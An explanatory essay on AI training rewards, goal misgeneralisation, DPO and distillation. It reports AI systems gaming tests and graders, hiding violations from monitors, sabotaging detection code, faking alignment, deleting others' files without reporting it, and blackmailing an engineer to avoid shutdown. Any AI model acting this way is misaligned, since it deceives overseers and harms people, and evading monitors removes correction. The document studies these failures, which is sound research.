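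Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In every run, this probability peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

### Whether judges keep up

AI judges improve as models improve. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better at identifying harmful replies. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel now agrees with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tasks. RAND found that an AI judge with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat non-expert people, using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

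But a better judge may share more of the policy's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, even after correcting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the most overlap among accurate models and among models that share a developer or architecture. Paying for a more advanced judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic judge and found that they made mistakes in the same places, even when the researchers used each company's higher tier.

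Overlapping errors make a panel of judges less useful. If two judges each accept 10% of bad answers and their errors are independent, both will accept the same bad answer 1% of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measured a correlation of 0.25 between models' errors on fixed claims, which would raise that figure to 3.25%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safety methods in general. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if their failures coincided completely.

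The overlap is greatest when a model grades itself. A model that wrongly believes two drugs are safe together may recommend them and then mark its own recommendation as correct. Models may also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points, although Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The bias was comparatively small on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Self-grading is therefore likely to be most trustworthy on work that is easiest to check objectively.

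## What goals a model learns from its rewards

Even if the judge never made a mistake, a model could still learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. This problem, called goal misgeneralisation, is the most direct challenge to the bottleneck claim.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested on levels where the coin was placed at random. The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level, but it missed the coin.

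The CoinRun reward was correct because the agent received it only for getting the coin. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which the reward was wrong. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Rewarding it for finishing instead would have addressed that problem.

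In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the CoinRun experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help improved its results, but when its requests depended on its internal state, it asked only after it had made a mistake.

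More varied training levels solve the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered across the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. To see why variety helps, suppose one agent seeks coins and another only runs right, and both always finish an ordinary level. If the coin is always at the end, both earn the full reward. If developers move the coin in 10% of levels, and the runner still hits it by accident in 59% of those, the runner earns about 96% of the full reward. With the same reward function, training can now favor the coin seeker, which earns about four percentage points more.

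Developers can vary a language model's training in the same way, but they cannot include every situation that matters. For example, they cannot safely train the model in a situation where it is too powerful for anyone to correct.

### Cotra's case that models will pursue approval

Running right is a harmless goal. In 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that the simplest way to build very capable AI would probably teach it a dangerous one. In the method Cotra has in mind, developers train one large model on many difficult tasks, from software to novels, and reward it for results that people rate highly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

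1. A capable enough model will understand that it is in training, who rates its work and what they are able to check.
2. Raters make systematic mistakes, so an honest answer sometimes earns less than a misleading one.
3. A model that does whatever gets the best rating earns as much as an honest model on most tasks, and more wherever the raters are wrong. Training therefore favours it.
4. If developers catch some deception and penalise it, the model may learn only to avoid the kinds they catch.
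5. Once such models do most of the work and people can no longer supervise them, the models may be able to get more of what they want by taking control, including control of the ratings.

The bridge report illustrates the third step. A model whose goal is to tell the railway company the truth writes the cautious version. If its goal is approval, it writes the confident version, because 70% of raters prefer it.

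A correct reward would remove the second step and the approval-seeker's advantage. The two models would then earn equal rewards, like the coin-seeker and the runner, and something other than the reward would determine which one training produced. Cotra's argument is therefore partly about wrong rewards and partly about generalisation. Cotra also allows that a model could pick up an unrelated goal and seek high ratings only to get through training with that goal intact.

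### Turner's case that reward is not the goal

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disputed the assumption behind such arguments in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would rather have the reward than the pizza. Turner argued that reinforcement learning would not produce such agents by default, because of the role reward plays in training.

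In methods such as PPO, the change to the network after an answer y to a request x is

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the network's weights, α is the step size and A is the answer's advantage, or how far it beat expectations. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely. The reward only sets how far they move and whether forwards or backwards. The network need not ever see the number. If an answer earned a high reward because the model reasoned carefully, training strengthens careful reasoning, and nothing in the formula also gives the model a desire for high numbers. A model that never tampers with its reward during training never receives an update in favour of tampering.

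Turner later limited the argument to methods of this kind, which adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for many other kinds of algorithms. For example, a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is designed to maximize reward.

The formula does not rule out Cotra's outcome either, so Turner's mechanism could produce a reward-seeker, though this is not guaranteed. Language models' training data includes a great deal about how developers train them. If a model happens to generate reasoning about what the grader will check, and the resulting answer scores well, the same update makes such reasoning more likely.

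| Situation | A model that pursues approval | A model with habits that reward has shaped |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that graders reward something its developers dislike | Follows the graders | Mostly carries on as before |
| It believes that nobody is watching | Has less reason to behave well | Behaves well as far as its habits carry over |
| It could take over the process that gives out rewards | Has a reason to do so | Has no special reason to do so |

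In 2022, Cotra thought models did not yet understand their situation well enough for experiments to settle much. Researchers have since tested the first prediction directly and found some evidence on the second. They have seen only small-scale versions of the third, such as agents that tamper with a scoring program.

### Whose side a model takes

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to please its developers behave alike as long as the two want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. The researchers, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, proceeded in four steps:

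1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which graders reward one thing and another party wants the opposite. In one version graders preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these documents. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models responded, so the model had no behaviour to copy.
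3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed.

The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because models tend to recognise such a statement as a test. They checked their method on three models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

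They then examined checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from the part of its training that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
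|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that graders reward finishing roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break a promise, and multiplied the odds by about 68 for the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint often described the conflict in its reasoning and then sided with the grader. On choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model also tended to favor the grader more as training went on, while the balance between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

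This is good evidence for Cotra's first prediction and fits poorly with a strong reading of Turner. A model that does what it believes graders reward, even when it believes its developers want something else, is close to a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. But Højmark and colleagues tested mainly programming tasks, and the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. Their measure also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, and the two could behave very differently once the grading stops.

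A companion study of the same training run, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), examined the model's written reasoning. By the end of capability training, o3 reasoned much more often about graders, hidden tests and monitors that its instructions did not mention. In alignment tests, it remarked that it might be in such a test in 20.6% of samples, up from 2%, although this part of its training included no alignment tasks. In one example, the model considered breaking an instruction not to use code, wondered whether anyone could tell, decided that they could, and obeyed. That fits the second prediction about approval-seekers, though a single transcript is weak evidence.

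Reasoning about graders did not consistently lead to worse conduct. In a task about an AI safety review board, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. OpenAI also reports that successful reward hacking remained very rare during this stretch of training. Attention to the grader therefore grew while the rewards, as far as anyone could tell, were mostly going to honest work, which matters for the bottleneck claim. Højmark and colleagues suggest this happened because working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that scores well in many settings. It helps even when the grader is right, for example because the model can identify which details an automatic check will look at.

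Alignment training removed some of this reasoning. In a task that tempts the model to falsify logs, reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing the old ones down. In an impossible programming task, reasoning about graders fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

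### How cheating spread to other misconduct

Rewards that do reinforce cheating can have wider effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic began with a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks, using invented documents or instructions in the prompt. One trick was to end a program early with a signal that the testing software treats as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in real programming environments that Anthropic had used to train its models and knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

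The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is direct evidence against a simple version of the alignment claim, since the preference training worked only in situations similar to those it covered.

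The researchers then added a line to the training prompt saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against its instructions, but learns only that this task allows cheating when it has permission.

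The reward and the rewarded behaviour were almost the same in both versions, yet the models turned out very differently, so the reward alone could not have determined what they learned. But preventing the cheating also prevented the misconduct, so a correct reward would have been enough in this case. Højmark and colleagues note later work in which inoculated models still generalised in undesirable ways.

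Anthropic's result may not be typical, because the researchers had supplied the idea of cheating and picked environments where it worked. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on the o3 checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour, but those models had rarely cheated successfully in training, so this hardly counts as a failed replication. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

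Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can also train a model to hide its cheating. Baum (2026) analyses these incentives in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and a penalty of 2 for a detected violation, and the monitor detects 20% of violations. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time outside them, its average reward is 0.4 for obeying the rules and 0.9 − (0.2 × 2) = 0.5 for breaking them. If the monitor improves to detect 30% of violations, the average reward for breaking the rules falls to 0.3. But training also strengthens whatever makes violations harder to see, and if the agent learns to cut detection to 15%, that reward rises to 0.6. Baum argues that an agent trained this way comes to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence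 of what people want, and that more training can then make it less safe.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to avoid this contest by controlling where the network stores the cheating. When a monitor detects a hack, their method confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even hacks that the monitor had missed, and the models still learned the intended task. The rewards remained faulty, so the improvement came from controlling how the models generalised from them. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

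### Cheating and scheming in 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how widely cheating varies among finished models. The company gave 20 models ordinary agent tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

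| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A range this wide among modern models suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal and that training on rewards does not have to produce frequent cheating. The figures do not show which choices matter. A developer could reach a low rate by closing loopholes in its training environments, by training against cheating directly, or by teaching the model to be careful when a task looks like a test. Companies publish too little about their rewards for outsiders to tell these explanations apart.

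Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tests of five leading models. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five took banned shortcuts, and when asked afterwards they called this wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. A model that recognises a rule and breaks it has not misunderstood what people want, so describing the rule more accurately would do little, though a reward that reliably penalised breaking it might help.

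In October, Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Neither simple picture predicts this well, because a model that cared only about its score would have no reason to protect other goals, and a bundle of habits would not plan for later models. The behaviour is closer to that of Cotra's model, which has its own goals and preserves them through training. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The model might then earn high rewards for behaviour that revealed little about those goals, and a correct reward would not expose them.

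Good behaviour is therefore hard to interpret. Also in October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that training on rewards has given the models the right goals, though the review does not establish what goals they have.

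In a series of lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026) summarises his argument in *Sock puppets* as being that models are rewarded in training for high scores rather than for helping people, and are learning to game the grading. Christiano's main example was a Claude agent in an AISI evaluation that posted malicious code to a public site and then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it.

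The example shows that an agent will deceive people to finish a task, but not that its goal was a high score. A model that had learned to finish tasks by any means would have done the same. The forecast also depends on how soon AI becomes much more capable than people, which researchers cannot determine by studying rewards. Christiano takes a middle position on the bottleneck claim. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

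### How much of the failure is the reward's fault

Most of the failures that researchers have traced began with a wrong reward. The overoptimised chatbots, the GPT-4o update that flattered users and the Anthropic models that cheated on programming tasks all did something that their training had rewarded. When researchers corrected the reward or closed the loophole, the problem shrank or disappeared. For failures of this kind, the bottleneck claim is largely right.

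How a model generalises from a faulty reward determines how much damage the reward does. The same faulty reward produced either a model that cheated narrowly or one that committed sabotage, depending on a line in the prompt. Generalisation can also cause failures without a faulty reward. CoinRun shows this for a small agent, and the o3 checkpoints suggest it for a large model, although unnoticed loopholes may have contributed to the o3 result. We cannot tell how much of the cheating in released models comes from faulty rewards and how much from generalisation without knowing what their training rewarded.

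The two causes also need different fixes. Developers can find a wrong reward by reading the answers that score well. But when a model with a wrong goal gives correct answers, those answers don't reveal the goal until the situation changes. Developers therefore have to vary the situation, as with the coin, or change what the model believes about it, as Højmark and colleagues did. To test the bottleneck claim more cleanly, researchers could train a capable model only on tasks where the reward is known to be right, then give it the promise test. If the model still sided with the grader, better rewards would not be enough.

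## Training without a separate reward model

Because a policy learns to exploit its reward model's mistakes, developers have looked for ways to train without a reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons. Others train it to imitate a model that already does well, or change the text it reads before anyone scores its answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without a reward network or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the known optimum of RLHF, in which the ideal policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by a normalising number Z. RLHF goes from a reward to a policy. DPO uses the same equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

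r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the ideal policy for some reward, and that reward depends on how far the policy has raised or lowered each reply's probability. Z is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every reply to a request, so it cancels from the difference in scores that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

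Developers can train the policy directly to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, using the same loss they would have used to train a reward model.

Suppose β is 0.1. The policy gives the preferred reply 7.4 times as often as the starting model did, a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected reply a twentieth as often, a log-ratio of −3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the probability assigned to the labeller's choice is σ(0.5), or 62%. If that choice was easy, 62% is too low, so training pushes the probabilities of the two replies further apart. As with a reward model, the push is proportional to the probability assigned to the wrong choice, here 38%. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

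In the DPO paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising, answering single requests and controlling the sentiment of text. It is also much simpler to run, because the model doesn't have to generate text during training.

DPO has no separate reward network, but it still learns an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀). Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a shift that is the same for every reply to a request. DPO therefore has the same difficulty as RLHF with raters who disagree, and it learns from the same mistaken labels. In the railway bridge example, its optimum favours the overconfident report exactly as strongly as RLHF's does.

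### Overoptimisation without a reward network

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. The experiments used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Quality generally rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When the penalty was weak, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

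The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest was more resistant. IPO did best, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. Its loss is lowest at a fixed margin between the two replies, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. Developers also could not use the training statistics to find the point where quality peaked, because among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was not clearly related to the quality of the summaries.

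A comparison constrains only the difference between the two replies' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 and −8 give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3, but in the first case the policy gives the preferred reply only a twentieth as often as before. The lost probability shifts to other replies, possibly ones that nobody has compared.

The paper illustrates this with three answers. Labellers have compared only two of them, and preferred each once. If the starting model gives all three equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the two compared answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time therefore minimises the loss, as does one that gives each 0.5% of the time and the third, unseen answer 99% of the time. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data. A reward model can also overrate an unseen answer, but in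 RLHF the policy writes such answers during training, so developers can at least read them and collect new labels.

These results are relevant to the bottleneck claim because removing the separate reward model did not eliminate overoptimisation. Part of the problem is therefore having too few comparisons to determine what the policy should do in cases they don't cover.

### Why a separate reward model can still help

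In theory, RLHF should have no advantage over DPO when both use the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that the two methods have the same solutions if policies and reward models can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. Training a reward model on the comparisons cannot add information about people's preferences and may lose some.

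In practice, the reward model helped. The researchers trained a policy with DPO on human comparisons of summaries, then trained a reward model on the same comparisons, from the same starting model. For the "online" version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred each policy's summaries to human-written ones.

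| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of ordinary DPO brought the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training does not explain the difference. The size of the gaps between scores can't explain it either, because both versions used the same loss and the online version used only the order of the summaries.

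Swamy and colleagues suggest that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, and that networks need less data to learn simpler rules. They compare this to a maze, where a few successful routes are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but learning to walk the maze directly requires examples of the right turn at every junction. DPO has to learn how to write good summaries from the comparisons alone. RLHF first learns a rule for recognising them and then uses computation to find a policy that writes them, so it considers only policies that are optimal for some fairly simple rule.

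They tested this explanation against others. Nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference, which suggests that online training doesn't help merely by supplying more examples. Online training still improved on DPO when every comparison came from one model, which suggests that the reward model's advantage doesn't come from learning on more varied data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which fits the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

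The explanation also predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. A second test replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. Computing this score requires the human summary, and a writer who had it could copy it. Online training did not improve the score, even though another pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, which shows there was still room to improve.

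This is good evidence for a small class of models on one task. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve the output, and in that test GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that require long planning, but did not test any. If they are right, a reward model is most useful where people can recognise good work they couldn't produce. It would help less with tasks like the bridge report, where judging may be as hard as writing.

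### Learning from a teacher

Developers who already have a good model can use it to train another. In ordinary distillation, which goes back to 2015, a "student" learns to match a "teacher", often by imitating text the teacher wrote. The student then never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher's text doesn't contain them. In on-policy distillation, as *Latent-MOPD* (2026) defines it, the student writes the response and the teacher scores every token of it. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives a common form of the score:

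Aₜ = log q(uₜ | hₜ) − log π(uₜ | hₜ)

Here uₜ is the token the student wrote, hₜ is everything before it, q is the teacher and π is the student. Suppose the student is writing the bridge report and calls the steel "modern", a word to which it gave a probability of 40%. If the teacher gives it 4%, the score is log(0.04/0.40) = −2.3, and training makes the word less likely there. If the student instead writes a word that it gave 5% and the teacher gives 60%, the score is +2.5. The teacher returns tens of thousands of these scores for the report, which show where it went wrong, while a pass-or-fail check would return only one result.

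The exact size of each score may not matter much. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced the scores with +1 when the teacher gave a token a higher probability than the student did and −1 when it gave a lower one, with comparable or better results.

On-policy distillation has become a standard way to combine several models. Lambert describes a three-stage recipe: developers fine-tune a general model, train copies of it to specialize in different fields, and then use these specialists to teach a single student model. He traces the recipe to MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a version with seven specialists. Each request goes to the specialist in its field, and the developers switch off all rewards from automatic checks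 while the student learns.

The last stage of such a recipe uses no reward, but the teachers learned from rewards earlier. In Lambert's account, each specialist goes through an older kind of post-training that includes reinforcement learning. A specialist that learned to write overconfident reports because raters preferred them would pass the habit on token by token, and developers couldn't tell from the student's training that the raters' mistake was the cause. Distillation is a good way to move abilities between models, but developers still have to decide how to reward the teacher.

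The teacher also passes on tendencies it had before post-training. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) found that the base model's influence can be stronger than that of post-training. The paper proposes subtracting the base model's preferences and teaching the student only the difference. This seems most useful when several teachers score the same response, since ordinary distillation did about as well when each update came from one teacher.

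### Choosing the text a model learns from

If a model's tendencies come partly from its base model, developers can try to improve them before post-training begins. Constitutional AI used written principles to judge answers, but developers can also put text about good conduct into the training data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only what the text contained about AI. They tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. For each of about 2,700 scenarios, they generated thousands of documents, including news articles, lectures and stories, in which an AI in a similar position acts well, with an explanation of why. They held back another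 1,500 scenarios to see whether the effect would carry over to them.

| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

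Adding good examples to the pretraining data worked much better than removing bad ones. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the examples only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Average scores across seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. However, the models only had to choose between two written options, which is far easier than behaving well over a long task, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning.

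Anthropic has applied the idea to much larger models. In tests published in 2025, Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in safety training, most of which was still RLHF on ordinary chats, without the tools that an agent uses. In other settings, the model seems to have acted the way its pretraining text led it to expect an AI in a dramatic story to act.

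Training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have), together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. Relying on a learned reward limited alignment here, as choosing examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked worse than choosing them with an AI judge. This was apparently because the preference model gave uncertain judgments about how an agent should behave in such cases.

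The most efficient dataset was also the least like the test. It had only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, but it produced as much improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was trained on test-like situations and almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later that year and was trained with the newer methods.

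Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used documents from Tice and colleagues in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The effects of text about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad conduct.

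*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) measured how easily later training overrides such text. In the study, models assign crews to trading runs in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and another describes dispatchers who maximise profit. GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, was midtrained on 190 million tokens about the charter and then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit always led to the same choice of crew. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced that rate to 13%. When asked about its values, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

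CoinRun had the same ambiguity because the coin was always at the end of the level. Here, the text determined which goal the model learned, but a few contrary examples outweighed it. Models also applied rules that appeared only in the documents inconsistently. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents.

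Reinforcement learning weakened the charter documents' effect even when the rewards favoured neither goal. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised examples, but by only 8 with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, most likely because they used training environments aimed at preventing harm, so the rewards and the documents encouraged the same behavior. They don't claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. The experiments by Baines and colleagues used simple tasks and mostly one run per setting, and AI companies may have better methods. On present evidence, though, training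 on good documents is a useful supplement to good rewards but can't make up for a reward that encourages bad behavior.

### Which methods can go beyond their data

To improve beyond its data, a model needs feedback on its new attempts that is not already in the data. A proof checker or a test suite provides this, but DPO on a fixed set of comparisons has no way to evaluate an unusual approach that no one has compared. DPO can still train a model to write better than its labellers and better than most of the replies they compared.

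A reward model can score that approach, as it did for the 25 new summaries in Swamy and colleagues' experiment. This let the policy learn more from the same comparisons, but the reward model extrapolates its scores from those comparisons, so developers need new labels to learn more about what people want.

On-policy distillation from a single teacher is limited because the student's score is highest when it matches the teacher exactly. Averaged over the student's own tokens, the score is the negative of the KL divergence between the two models. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that distilled translation models came close to models that had gone through the full post-training, but did not consistently match them. A student with seven teachers could become more versatile than any of them. To surpass each specialist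 in its own field, however, it would normally need further training with another signal, such as the automatic checks that Motif 3's developers switched off.

Training on curated text can produce good conduct in situations the text never describes, as the held-back scenarios showed. The text can even come from the model being trained. Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write the advice conversations and revised its answers to fit the constitution, and training on the results made it behave better than it had by default. The model had evidently learned more about good conduct than its default behavior reflected. However, this method depends on that earlier learning and cannot correct the model's misreadings of the constitution.

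Developers may be able to get much of what they want without going beyond the data. Lambert's *RLHF Book* reports that a small open model, OLMoE, rose from 35 to 48 on an average of popular benchmarks when its developers changed the post-training and left most of the pretraining as it was. Lambert takes this as a sign that base models contain a lot of unused ability. Such methods could contribute a good deal to a system that matched skilled humans, provided that the necessary skills were already present in its pretraining text and its teachers.

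## Proposed designs that do not rest on human ratings

Some researchers doubt that text, teachers and comparisons, which all come from people or earlier models, can take AI to general intelligence. They want systems to learn from the results of their own actions. Others would have systems infer people's wishes from their ordinary behaviour, or would train systems only to explain and predict. None of these designs needs a person to rate answers, but each still needs a source of information about what people want.

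### Whether reward is enough

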